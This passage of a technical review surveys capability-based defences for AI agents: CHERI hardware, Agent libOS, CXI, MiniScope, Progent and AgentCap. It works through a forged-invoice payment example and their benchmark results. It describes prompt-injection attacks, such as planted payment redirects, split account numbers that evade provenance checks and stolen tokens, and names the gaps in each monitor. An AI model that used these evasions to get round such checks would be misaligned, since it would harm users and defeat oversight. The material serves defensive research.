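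The heap scavenging test was also easier than a real attack would be, because the sample code received the address of a freed block already known to be interesting. Earlier work cited in the paper found that one alternative memory allocator resisted the attack.

None of the four attacks forged or widened a capability. Guzairov and colleagues blame the operating systems, compilers and loaders, not the architecture. This is fair, and it explains how the attacks can coexist with the proofs. *Morello-Cerise* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) proves that code on Morello can keep a variable out of an attacker's reach, but in its example the attacker has no access to the loader or the memory allocator, both of which real libraries usually need.

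The distinction matters less to someone who wants to confine an agent. The loader and the allocator are part of the trusted computing base, and a capability that either of them exposes by accident is as useful to an attacker as one the operator granted on purpose. The researchers recommend sealing the loader's handle and erasing freed memory before reuse. They did not test these fixes, and erasing memory would slow programs down.

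### Access to freed memory

Revocation works differently in CHERI than in seL4, because CHERI capabilities can be anywhere in a program's memory. When a program frees a block, the allocator puts it in quarantine. Periodically, a sweep searches memory and registers for capabilities that still point to quarantined blocks, and disables them. The sweep can do this reliably because tags distinguish capabilities from numbers that happen to look like them. The allocator can reuse a block only after the sweep is complete.

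Old capabilities to a freed object still work until the next sweep. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (Schreyer, 2026), a master's thesis carried out at the telecoms company Ericsson, shows this with a short test program that frees an object and then successfully calls a function through the old capability. After a sweep, the same call causes an exception.

This gap is less dangerous than it sounds because nobody else can receive the block during that time, so the old holder can only see or change what was there before. But a tool may still have access to a buffer of private data just after an agent platform frees it. Erasing the data before freeing the buffer keeps the tool from reading it in that time.

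### Physical faults

Schreyer mainly asked what happens if an attacker can make the hardware itself misbehave. CHERI's designers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. Attackers can flip bits in a chip with lasers or electromagnetic pulses, or make it skip part of an instruction by disturbing its power supply. Some methods need no physical access. In the best known, Rowhammer, a program flips bits by repeatedly reading nearby memory.

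Schreyer simulated such faults in an emulator of a CHERI processor. One or two faults in exactly the right place were enough to defeat a protection:

- One flipped tag bit turned an ordinary number into a working capability.
- One flipped bit in the bounds let a program write past the end of a 16-byte buffer. The next variable recorded whether the user had been authorised, and after one extra byte of input the program printed "access granted".
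- One flipped bit in the table of freed blocks made the sweep miss an old capability. The allocator then reused the memory, so two parts of the program held capabilities for the same block.
- One or two faults let an attacker redirect the program to a different function.

A more complicated attack, adapted from a known exploit against a file-transfer server, failed because CHERI's larger pointers made the attacker's input too long for the buffer. The input would have fit on a 32-bit version, but the attacker would still have needed separate faults to restore the tags on at least eight capabilities.

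The emulator always flipped the intended bit at the intended moment. Real faults often hit neighbouring bits as well, so the counts are minimums. The thesis includes no estimate of how often an attack would succeed on a real chip. Schreyer considers Rowhammer less precise than a laser, but it is still the method to worry about on a server that runs agent-written code, because the attacker may be able to choose that code. Possible defences include error-correcting memory and comparing the tags with a second copy.

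### Costs and available hardware

A tag for every 128 bits adds about 0.8% to memory, and Watson and colleagues report that their tag table takes up less than 1%. Pointers double in size, which matters more for programs that use many of them. An early version of the tag table caused many extra memory accesses, but a later design skips regions without capabilities, which made the extra traffic minimal for most common workloads.

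Dividing a program into compartments involves a trade-off between protection and programming work. *Software Compartmentalization Trade-Offs with Hardware Capabilities* (Kressel, Lefeuvre and Olivier, 2023) describes two ways of sharing data between compartments, tested by splitting up the SQLite database and the LibSodium cryptography library on a Morello chip. In the first, a programmer replaces each shared pointer with a capability for exactly the data needed. This gives tight protection and works with any number of compartments, but requires rewriting the code inside each one. In the second, two compartments share a region of memory. The programmer only has to mark which data goes there, but both compartments can access the whole region at any time, and three compartments cannot share a region this way.

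Kressel and colleagues report that the slowdown was similar to that of other methods for isolating parts of a program within one address space. They cite a target of less than 5%, set by DARPA, the US defence research agency, for applications that put individual functions in separate compartments. The amount of rewriting may deter more developers than the slowdown. To isolate an existing document parser, for example, a platform could use the first method if the parser is small, but might have to accept the second if it is large.

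Few operators could use CHERI for an agent now. Morello is a research prototype. Codasip, a company that licenses processor designs, announced a CHERI processor for the open RISC-V instruction set in 2023, and members of the RISC-V standards body have drafted a common specification. As of 2019, Watson and colleagues had only sketched a version for x86, which many servers use. seL4 and Capsicum run on ordinary machines, but moving an agent to seL4 would mean replacing much of the software it normally relies on.

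### An agent on capability hardware

Suppose an assistant that reads mail and pays bills runs on a CHERI machine. Its model runs on a graphics processor or on another company's servers. The CHERI machine runs the software that passes text to and from the model, a tool runner that carries out the model's tool calls, and any code the model writes.

CHERI is well suited to confining code that the model writes. If the model writes a C program to process an attachment, the operator can compile it for CHERI and run it in a compartment that has capabilities only for the attachment and an output buffer. The compartment confines the program whether it is buggy or malicious, as long as the loader and allocator don't leak further capabilities. The operator also has to restrict the program's system calls, for instance with Capsicum, because a program that can open any file by name can reach another program's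 data without a capability for its memory.

Python code is harder to confine this way. CHERI can stop bugs in the Python interpreter from corrupting memory, but the processor treats the interpreter as one program, and a script can use any function the interpreter offers. Scripts that need different rights have to run in separate compartments or processes.

The operator can also protect the tool runner by putting the parser for incoming mail in one compartment and the bank login in another. An attacker who exploits a bug in the parser then can't read the login.

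Other parts of the agent are outside CHERI's control:

- The mail provider's server. CHERI tags exist only in the local machine's memory and do not travel over a network. The server receives a login token and a request, and decides for itself what the token permits.
- The graphics processor. It reads and writes memory with its own circuits, which CHERI's checks in the main processor do not cover. Its designers would have to add similar checks, or the operator would have to restrict which memory the device can reach.
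- The meaning of a payment. An account number is ordinary data. The processor can control which code reads it, but a correct number and an attacker's number look the same to it.

The last of these matters most for prompt injection. If an attacker changes the account number in a bill and the model copies the new number into a payment call, every memory access is still legitimate.

Sealed capabilities can narrow this gap. Say the user approves a payment of up to £50 to the electricity company. A trusted payment component could record the payee and the limit in its own memory and give the tool runner a sealed capability for that record. The runner could not change the payee or the limit. It could only hand the capability back to the payment component, which would unseal it and pay that company.

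The model can't hold a capability, because it produces only text. It might write "electricity payment", and the runner would then look for the matching sealed capability. If there are several, text from a stranger could influence which one the model names. The runner would be searching its own capabilities on the model's behalf, which is the mistake Miller and colleagues warned about. The seal limits the damage to payments that somebody has approved.

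### Agent libOS

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) moves the checks up to the level of files, payments and messages. It describes a software layer between an agent and its tools that runs in an ordinary Python process, without capability hardware. Zhang designed it for agents that change while they run, by writing new tools, loading new skills or starting other agents. The aim is to let these agents make new requests without gaining new rights.

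A capability in this system names a particular resource, such as a folder or a method on a remote server. It also lists the permitted operations and the holder, and may have an expiry date or a limited number of uses. Before any action, the software checks all of the following:

- the agent's process is still running
- it holds a capability for the action
- the action falls within a ceiling set for the task
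- a fixed rule or a person has approved it
- the budget has not run out

Passing one check does not make up for failing another, so a person's approval does not replace a missing capability. A separate check covers where data may go. The software labels data by sensitivity and compares the label with a list of trusted destinations that the model can't edit.

These checks happen where the software accesses the resource, not in the tool description the model reads. Zhang uses Git, a program for managing versions of code, to explain why. Git accepts so many options and configuration files that a model writing its own Git commands could run other programs or send code to a new address, even if a filter blocked the obvious options. Agent libOS offers only a fixed set of Git operations on one repository, and sending code out requires permission for the exact destination.

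Zhang tested the system on 33 scripted tasks and compared it with simpler setups and with versions that each lacked one protection. The scripts attempted permitted and forbidden actions and did not use a language model.

| Setup | Unauthorised actions among those carried out | Permitted actions wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent libOS | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |
| Tools called directly | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
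| Confirmation step around each tool | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
| Whole categories of tools blocked | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 |
| Agent libOS without separate namespaces | 2 of 121 | 0 of 119 |
| Agent libOS without weaker rights for child agents | 1 of 120 | 0 of 119 |

The zeros show that the checks work on the cases Zhang thought of, but they are weak evidence about other attacks, because Zhang designed both the system and the tasks. The simpler setups are also deliberately weak, and the test software only simulated some of their actions. The versions with one part removed are more informative, because each unauthorised action there traces back to a specific missing protection. Removing the approval check at the point of action led to no unauthorised actions, so these tasks provide no evidence that the check is needed to prevent them.

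Zhang also ran a real model through four kinds of task, three times each. In one, the agent had to give a customer a partial refund through a web page that contained a planted instruction. All 12 runs were safe and completed the task. Even if the runs were independent, this result would be compatible with a failure rate of about 20%. Zhang did not repeat the runs without Agent libOS, so the model may have ignored the planted text on its own, leaving the checks with nothing to stop.

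Another experiment compared showing the model all its tools at once with revealing them as needed, while its rights stayed the same. Over 15 pairs of runs, revealing tools as needed cut the text sent to the model by about a third but required more calls. Each method got 13 of 15 runs fully right. Zhang makes no claim about how much the system's checks slow an agent down.

Agent libOS addresses a problem that memory capabilities don't have. If the machine crashes just after sending a payment, the software may have no record of whether the payment went through, and repeating it could pay the bill twice. Agent libOS records each intended action before taking it. After a restart, it marks the outcome of an interrupted action as unknown and doesn't retry it automatically. It handled all six crash points in Zhang's main recovery test correctly.

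The weak point of Agent libOS is that its trusted computing base includes the Python interpreter, the database and the host operating system. Some tools are separate programs that run with the full rights of the host account. If the agent is allowed to run one, the program can do things that Agent libOS never checks. Zhang recommends putting such programs in containers or small virtual machines. CHERI compartments or Capsicum could provide part of this isolation, while Agent libOS would decide which payments and messages to allow.

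## From a request in words to an access right

Hardware and kernels can enforce a grant, which is the set of rights issued for a task before the agent uses any of them, but someone still has to decide what the grant contains. In a capability system, a program designates a resource by passing a capability for it, and that capability also carries the permission to use the resource. A user who types "pay the plumber's invoice" and a model that writes a tool call both produce strings rather than capabilities, so some other component has to work out which file, payee and account the strings refer to.

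If that component can open any file or pay any account, and acts on any string it receives, it is a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. The command shell that opens files for `cat` also acts with the user's full rights, but this is safe because the file names come straight from the user. An agent's tool runner lacks this protection because it looks up strings that the model wrote, possibly after reading a stranger's email.

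Nobody seems to have a complete solution. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found no framework that applies object-capability rules all the way from the user to the tool. It calls combining those rules with natural-language tasks "unexplored".

### The plumber's invoice

Suppose a plumber emails an invoice for a boiler repair, and the customer tells an assistant, "Pay the plumber's invoice." A payment has to specify five things.

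| What the payment must fix | What the user supplied | What the invoice adds |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | "the plumber", without a name | Dale Plumbing |
| Account | nothing | 20418836 |
| Amount | nothing | £180 |
| Date | nothing | within 14 days |
| Number of payments | one, by implication | nothing |

The customer has clearly authorised a payment but specified very little about it. The account number, which determines who gets the money, appears only in the invoice. That makes it untrusted, since anyone can send an email that looks like an invoice. Even "the plumber's invoice" is ambiguous if the inbox contains two.

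A monitor can record argument provenance, or whether each value in a tool call came from the user or from untrusted content. If it admits only values from the user, it blocks payment of both forged and genuine invoices, because the user never typed an account number.

Suppose instead that it also admits values from the invoice the user asked the agent to pay. The honest payment now goes through, but so does a payment to a thief who changed the account number on the invoice. Each field has the same recorded provenance in both calls, so a rule that checks only this provenance cannot allow one and refuse the other. It would also need some other fact about the account.

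The software could ask the customer to confirm the payment. The customer knows roughly what the repair should cost, so they would notice an inflated amount, but they probably would not notice a wrong account number. The reassuring name beside the number may come from the same forged invoice. Confirmation guards against a wrong account number only if the customer compares the number with another source, such as an earlier bill.

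A verified payee list stores the result of such a comparison. The customer checks the plumber's account once, perhaps by phone, and saves it under a name. The payment component then takes the account number from the list. It has to look up this plumber's entry. If it only checked that the invoice's number was on the list, any other listed payee could forge an invoice with their own number. The list doesn't help with a new plumber's first invoice, and the amount still comes from the email.

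| Rule | Honest invoice | Invoice with a thief's account number |
|---|---|---|
| Admit only values the user typed | blocked | blocked |
| Also admit values from the invoice | paid | thief paid |
| Ask the user to confirm the details | paid | thief paid unless the user notices |
| Take the account from a verified list | paid if the plumber is listed | thief not paid |

### How an agent differs from Hardy's compiler

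Surapani and colleagues identify three differences between an agent and the classic confused deputy:

- The agent's decisions depend on its prompt and partly on chance, while the compiler followed fixed code.
- Authority is spread among users, operators, the software that runs the agent, sub-agents and outside services.
- The hostile request arrives as content in a document or a tool's reply, not as an explicit call.

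In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can identify the caller but can't tell that an email prompted the call.

A capability system's proofs about what a program can reach hold however the program chooses its messages, so unpredictable decisions do not undermine them. The way the hostile request arrives is a bigger problem, because a model has no separate input for the account number where a programmer could require a capability.

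The summary task is also easier to protect than the plumber's payment, because a read-only grant would stop the attack. Surapani and colleagues go too far when they claim that a confused deputy "cannot arise" under object-capability rules, because Rajani and colleagues proved that an attacker can still influence a deputy's choice among its own resources. An agent with the right to pay several people is exposed to this influence.

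*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why checking the tool call alone is not enough. An instruction to delete a file may be routine cleanup or an attack, depending on who gave it and what the user wanted. Telling them apart requires knowing which input led to the action, where that input came from and what the task was for. Siu and colleagues represent this knowledge as "oracle functions", which return the right answer by definition, and they accept that perfect versions may not exist in practice. A perfect oracle would settle the plumber's case by identifying who chose the account number, but real mail software can at best identify the mailbox that sent the invoice, and a thief may have broken into the plumber's mailbox.

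### Giving each field its own rule

Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI) applies separate rules to the parts of a tool call. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, designed it to prevent "authority laundering", where a value that should only inform the agent ends up controlling an action. Under CXI, untrusted text cannot directly fill any field that affects what a call does. It can do so only through a "typed release", which works like this:

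1. The model proposes a value it found in untrusted text, such as the path of a file named in an error log.
2. Trusted code converts the value to a standard form and checks it against trusted records.
3. If the value passes, the code issues a release that lets it fill one named field.

A release for the file path can't be used to choose the tool or mark a change as approved. The agent may still quote the rest of the log in a comment, but the comment's text counts as untrusted again if another agent reads it.

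In the plumber example, a release could let the account number from the invoice fill the account field. Whether this is safe depends entirely on the check in step 2. A format check would accept a thief's account number, because it has the right number of digits. A check against a verified payee list would reject it, but then the protection comes from the list. CXI itself limits what else the invoice can influence. It also requires a separate single-use permission to call the tool, with a limit on retries, so the invoice can't trigger a second payment.

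Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on 400 coding tasks, with these results:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Completed safely | 231 |
| Software could not parse the model's output | 73 |
| No authorisation for the proposed change | 61 |
| Change authorised and made, but task not completed | 35 |

No action ran without the authority the policy required. This is good evidence that the gate enforces its policy, but weaker evidence that the policy is right, because a forged value that passed a weak check would count as authorised. Santos-Grueiro treats the quality of those checks as a separate problem. The completion rate of 58% looks low, though some failures were the model's own errors and might have happened without the gate.

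### Rights smaller than a whole application

A precise grant is useless if the application can't enforce it. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes current access as all or nothing. To let an agent add one event to a calendar, the user has to give it the whole programming interface, which also lets it read and change other events. An agent that checks a calendar in a web browser sees everything else on the page. An agent asked to find room for a meeting might delete an existing appointment.

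In AC4A, each application arranges its resources in a tree. In a calendar, for example, years contain months, which contain days. A permission combines part of the tree with an action, so `Year(2026)::Month(October)::Day(15)` with "read" lets the agent read one day's events. A calendar can also offer "create" as a separate action, which lets the agent add an event but not delete any.

When the agent makes a call, AC4A works out which permissions the call needs and subtracts the ones the agent has. It allows the call only if nothing remains. Suppose an agent tries to read the events for 14, 15 and 16 October but has permission only for the first two days. The 16th remains, so AC4A refuses the call. The same permissions work in a browser, where the application has to map parts of a page to the resources they show.

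Sharma and Grossman trust the application to make that mapping correctly and the user to grant the right permissions. Data can still reveal more than the tree suggests. For example, an agent that is allowed to read only this week's events can learn about next week's from an event marked "weekly".

A calendar suits this approach because the user can say "October" before the agent has read anything. A bank could define an equally narrow permission for one payment to one account, but whoever grants it would need to know the account number at that point.

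OAuth is a standard that lets people authorise one application to act on their account with another without sharing a password. Its permissions, called scopes, usually cover a type of operation, such as sending email, whatever the recipient or content. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes treating the user's concrete request as the authorisation for each operation it implies, including the values involved, with no permission left over afterwards. This suits a request like "pay £180 to account 20418836", but "pay the plumber's invoice" leaves the most important value to be found in the invoice. Surapani and colleagues add that dividing a task into authorised operations can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended.

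### Grants written by operators and users

The company that deploys an agent can write one policy for each application. Surapani and colleagues describe how the large cloud providers support this. Amazon's policies limit an agent to certain groups of actions, Google's platform can attach separate credentials to each tool, and Microsoft's assigns roles. An attacker's email can't change such a policy, because an administrator wrote it beforehand. But the same policy applies to every task, so it can allow the agent to use the payment service without establishing that a particular payment belongs to a particular request.

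Templates are somewhat more specific. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes a ceiling on rights for each job role, a classifier that identifies the type of task, and a list of forbidden combinations. A template for paying bills might allow an agent to read one document and make one payment, up to £500, to a listed payee. It would suit the plumber's invoice if the plumber were on the list. If the classifier misidentifies the task, the ceiling limits the damage. But users keep asking for things no template covers.

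User confirmation is more flexible, but it interrupts people. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, found four patterns in use:

- Every call: Claude asks before each call to a custom tool server and shows the arguments.
- Risky calls only: Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks before actions such as using the network.
- Once, at the start: ChatGPT and Claude ask the user to approve a fixed set of permissions when connecting a service such as Gmail.
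- Never: people who build their own agents often give them broad access and no prompts.

Only the first pattern reliably shows the customer the plumber's account number before the money leaves, but people who see a prompt for every call may stop reading the prompts. Surapani and colleagues say a useful prompt should appear only at meaningful decisions, show the operation, its arguments and the sources that influenced it, and let the user edit or narrow the action. For the plumber's payment, the most useful line would be something like "This account number comes from an email and differs from the one you paid in March."

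### MiniScope: the smallest set of scopes for a plan

MiniScope, by Zhu and colleagues, calculates the grant, so nobody has to write it:

1. The agent submits a plan of the tool calls it wants to make. MiniScope does not trust the agent or its plan.
2. A solver finds the cheapest set of OAuth scopes that covers the plan.
3. The user approves any new scopes for one operation, for the session or permanently.
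4. A checker tests each call against the approved scopes and attaches the user's real credentials only if the call passes.

If an email tells the agent to delete a message, the agent's new plan needs an additional scope, so the user sees a request for it. In Zhu and colleagues' example, the user asked only for a reply to an email, but the agent requests permission to send and delete messages. The request fails and the task stops, so the reply isn't sent either.

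The solver chooses scopes that together cover every planned call and minimise Σ cost(v)·xᵥ, where cost(v) is the number of operations scope v permits and xᵥ is 1 if the solver chooses v and 0 if it doesn't. A solver is necessary because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy, so choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately may not give the smallest total.

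The result is the least privilege only under that definition of cost. Suppose a task needs to read one calendar entry. One scope permits this and five other kinds of reading, while another permits this and deletion. Neither scope contains the other, but the solver would choose the one with deletion because it permits two operations instead of six. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether their optimum is unique. They do let developers substitute another cost model, which could give deletion more weight. The hierarchy also compares only operations, not data, so it treats read access to public events as equivalent to read access to the user's own events.

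Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a language model generated for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. When asked to choose the minimum permissions themselves, proprietary language models found the optimum 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. The researchers defined the optimum using the MiniScope solver's own definition of least privilege, which favours the solver. MiniScope also identified six real connectors with more permissions than they needed. It added at most 7% to running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate was between 18% and 60%, depending on the type of user.

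The evaluation measured permissions, delay and user effort, but not whether attacks succeeded. MiniScope explicitly doesn't cover attacks that stay within a granted scope, such as the same tool call with different arguments. Once the customer grants a scope for payments, MiniScope doesn't distinguish a payment to the plumber's account from one to a thief's account.

### Progent: a model writes the policy

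*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that cover arguments as well as tools. A rule might allow messages on Slack only if the recipient is "alice". Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before it receives any tool results.

That policy may be too narrow to finish the task. In one example, the user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice. Only after reading the email does the agent learn that it also has to read other messages and post a summary on Slack. Progent therefore lets the policy change after a tool call:

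1. A model looks at the user's request and the tool call, but not the result, and decides whether an update might be needed.
2. If so, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
3. An SMT solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, compares the old and new policies.
4. Progent applies the new policy automatically if it permits no new calls. Otherwise it asks for approval.

If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P permits, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). An update that removes ten permissions and adds one therefore counts as an expansion. The set of permitted calls can't grow without approval, even if hostile text controls the model that proposes updates. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee "monotonic confinement". On AgentDojo, 6% of updates were expansions.

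The table shows how often attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer.

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Utility stayed close to its level without the defence. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures there involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

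In the runs behind the main figure of 1.0%, Progent approved every expansion, a setting Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. The solver's comparison therefore never blocked anything, so the figure is not evidence for the guarantee. The low rate shows that GPT-4o wrote good policies and was hard to fool into loosening them, at least with these attacks. Refusing every expansion reduced the rate slightly further.

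The 0% result depends on a capable reviewer, who Shi and colleagues assumed would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients and would reject any update that added a malicious address. The plumber's customer may not be able to recognise a malicious account number. Shi and colleagues also left out two AgentDojo tasks in which planted text steers the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that use only the rights a task needs.

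Progent has fewer attacks to stop when the agent uses a newer model. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the attack success rate was 6.8% without Progent and 0.5% with it. Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks designed for Progent, including text that told the policy writer to allow all tools. These raised the attack success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists several limitations of Progent. A primary one is that it checks only tool calls, so it does nothing about attacks on the text an agent writes. People also make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and hostile tool results may cause an update to relax the rules. The solver addresses this last problem only if someone is prepared to refuse expansions.

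### Policies fixed before and after reading

An attacker's text can't influence a policy that was complete before the agent read that text. CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), relies on this. Before any repository text or tool output is available, the host software uses a prediction of the rights needed to set an upper limit for the whole task. Any sub-agents' rights must fall within that limit. The drawback is that someone or something has to predict what the task will need. Predicting too few rights blocks legitimate work, while predicting too many leaves extra rights that an attacker could use.

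| Method | Who or what decides the grant | Could untrusted text influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator policy | an administrator | no |
| CapScope's ceiling | host software, from a prediction | no |
| Progent's first policy | a model, from the user's request and the tool list | no |
| Progent's updates | a model, with approval for expansions | yes |
| MiniScope | a solver, from the agent's plan, with user approval | yes, if the agent has already read some |

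Neither kind of policy handles the plumber's account number well. A policy written before the agent reads the invoice can't include the number unless somebody has already verified it, and one written afterwards may include the thief's account number instead.

Progent's automatic updates can make this worse. Suppose the first policy allows one payment to any account, since the customer didn't name one. The agent reads a forged invoice, and the policy writer restricts payments to the account number on the invoice. The update only removes permissions, so Progent applies it without asking anyone. The policy now allows a payment to the thief and blocks one to the plumber. Monotonic confinement still holds, because the first policy already allowed a payment to the thief. Progent's own Slack example uses the same kind of update, with a recipient's name that came from a tool.

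A first policy that allowed no payments would avoid this, because adding the account would count as an expansion and Progent would ask the customer to approve it. But the customer would see the same unfamiliar account number as in an ordinary confirmation. With a verified payee list, the first policy, set before the agent opens the invoice, could instead allow one payment to Dale Plumbing up to a limit the customer sets. The invoice would then determine only the amount, within that limit.

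## Benchmark tests of rights checked at every tool call

A rule such as "one payment, to Dale Plumbing" protects the customer only if software applies it to every tool call the model writes. Researchers have built monitors that do this and counted the attacks that still succeed. Few do, and in some tests none do, but the results depend heavily on who wrote the policy and which attacks the researchers tried.

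### Signed tokens, from macaroons to AgentCap

If a monitor runs on a different machine from the tool it protects, it can send its decision to that tool in a signed token, but not in a hardware tag or a kernel table.

In *Macaroons* (2014), Birgisson, Politz and colleagues described a token that any holder can weaken without contacting the server that issued it. The server has a secret key K and computes a signature over the token's identifier:

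s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

HMAC is a kind of checksum that nobody can compute without the key. A holder who wants to pass on a weaker right adds a condition and replaces the signature:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only before noon")

The recipient gets s₁ but not s₀. It can add further conditions in the same way, but removing this one would require s₀, which it can't work out from s₁. The server checks the token by repeating the whole calculation from K. The drawback is that anyone who can check a macaroon this way has K, so they can also make new ones.

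AgentCap uses Ed25519, a signature scheme with separate keys for signing and checking. The policy engine, which decides on requests, signs each token with a private key. The gateway in front of the tools needs only the matching public key, so it can check tokens but not issue them. AgentCap also issues a new token for each call, whereas a macaroon may last as long as its conditions allow.

### One payment through AgentCap

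Suppose a user asks an agent to look through recent transactions and then send £60 to Maria at account 31926819. In a note on one transaction, a stranger tells the agent to send the money to account 77104852 instead.

The model writes a call to `send_money` with a recipient, an amount and a declared intent, which it chooses from a fixed list in the tool's description. Software around the tool passes the call to the policy engine, which makes seven checks. The table shows how the `send_money` rules that Suresh and Gao publish from their banking policy apply to an honest call and to one the model was deceived into making.

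| What the policy engine checks | Payment to Maria | Payment to the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is not locked in a sandbox | pass | pass |
| The tool is in the catalogue | pass | pass |
| The recipient appears in trusted text | pass | fail |
| The declared intent is "pay bill" or "send payment" | pass | pass |
| The agent's trust score is at least 0.8 | pass | pass |
| The agent holds a valid token for reading the balance | pass | pass |
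| The new right does not complete a forbidden combination | pass | pass |

Only the recipient check distinguishes the two payments. The intent check does not help here because the model supplies the intent, and a deceived model can truthfully declare that it is sending a payment. Suresh and Gao accept that the declaration is not evidence of good behaviour. The declaration ties the token to one approved purpose, which stops the agent from reusing the token for another.

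If every check passes, the policy engine writes a token with 13 fields, including the agent, session, action, resource, intent, expiry time and number of calls allowed. This token lasts 30 seconds and permits one call. The engine signs the fields, so changing them invalidates the signature. The gateway then checks the signature, the expiry time, the remaining calls and whether anyone has revoked the token. It also checks that the token names the agent presenting it and matches the action and resource in the call. Then it forwards the payment.

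None of the 13 fields contains the recipient or the amount. The token's resource is transfers from the user's bank account, so the token would cover a payment to either person. The protection depends on the surrounding software sending the bank the same recipient that the policy engine checked. This is consistent with Suresh and Gao's assumptions, since they include that software in the trusted computing base. A signature over the recipient would remove the dependence on that software.

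The published rules also require trusted support only for the recipient, not for the amount, so all seven checks would pass if Maria had written the note herself and asked for £600.

A stranger whose note causes one refused call could block the user's real payment, because the refusal lowers the trust score. The score starts at 0.8 by default, and each refused call multiplies it by 0.7, so one refusal takes it to 0.56, below the minimum for `send_money`. Each normal call then closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so the agent would need 79 normal calls before it could pay anyone. Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of trust settings, and the legitimate request in each trial still succeeded, so the problem may not arise for rights with a lower minimum.

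### Copied tokens

Planted text can get a model to leak any token the model can read, and the token's signature shows who issued it but not who is presenting it.

AgentCap binds each token to an agent and a session, so someone who steals a token must also impersonate that agent. How hard this is depends on how the gateway identifies agents. If it relies on a name in the request, the thief can copy the name too. If the agent's software has to sign each request with a private key that never enters the model's context, the thief can't use the token without that key.

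PORTICO, the monitor for coding agents in *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), avoids readable tokens. It gives the model short labels such as `g0001:r1` and keeps the rights in a table on the server, much as an operating system kernel does. The server accepts a label only for the task, resource and operation it belongs to.

Neither approach helps against the attacks in AgentDojo and InjecAgent, because the attacker persuades the token's rightful holder to use it and doesn't need to steal it.

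### Tracing where an argument came from

The check that caught the stranger's payment relies on argument provenance. In AgentCap, the policy writer labels each source of text as trusted or untrusted. The user's request is trusted, as are selected fields the application controls. Free text from emails, documents and tool results is untrusted. AgentCap records the values each source supplies while the agent works. It refuses a protected argument if its value came only from untrusted sources, but allows a value that appears in both kinds.

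This rule looks for the value but ignores what the user meant by it. If the user writes "Pay Maria at 31926819, and never send anything to 77104852 again", both numbers appear in trusted text, so a payment to either would pass.

The rule also blocks honest payments like the plumber's, where the account number appears only in an untrusted email.

Matching becomes harder when the model rewrites a value. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that recognises protected values after changes of case or spacing and in several standard encodings. It misses paraphrases, translations and short fragments. An attacker could give an account number in two halves and ask the agent to join them, and the result would match nothing in the attacker's text. Short values cause false matches, because a number such as 60 may appear in harmless text by coincidence.

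### AgentCap's results

Suresh and Gao ran AgentDojo and InjecAgent with and without AgentCap, using the same tasks, attacks and model settings.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with | Utility under attack, without → with | Fall in utility without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
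| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% | 5.9 points |

The attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o were of three kinds:

- The attacker wanted the agent to write something in its answer, which involves no tool call.
- The attacker chose an argument that the policy did not protect.
- The policy protected the argument, but the attacker's value came through a field that nobody had labelled.

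The last two are gaps in the policy. GPT-5.4 ran under the same policies, with the same gaps, so its result of zero is partly due to the model itself. A more easily fooled model or a better attack could exploit the gaps again.

Suresh and Gao wrote the policies from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's user tasks, then froze them before the test runs. For InjecAgent, they also used the benchmark's list of which tool each request legitimately needs. They wrote no rules against particular attack texts, but they had an advantage over real operators, who usually can't read users' requests before writing a policy.

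That affects their comparison with Progent, in which a model writes the policy for each request. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent completed 68.04% of tasks without attacks and 59.64% under attack. AgentCap completed 78.35% and 74.88%, respectively, and had a lower attack success rate. Suresh and Gao explain that Progent's policies often blocked legitimate calls because the model had not anticipated their arguments. This criticism is fair, but the comparison is partly between people who knew the tasks and a model that saw them one at a time.

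Smaller tests isolated some of AgentCap's parts. In a scenario with three malicious calls, AgentCap blocked all three and completed the task. A simpler system that limited only the lifetime of a right and the number of calls let eight calls through before the right ran out, because such limits don't distinguish malicious calls from legitimate ones. Issuing an AgentCap token and verifying it each took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

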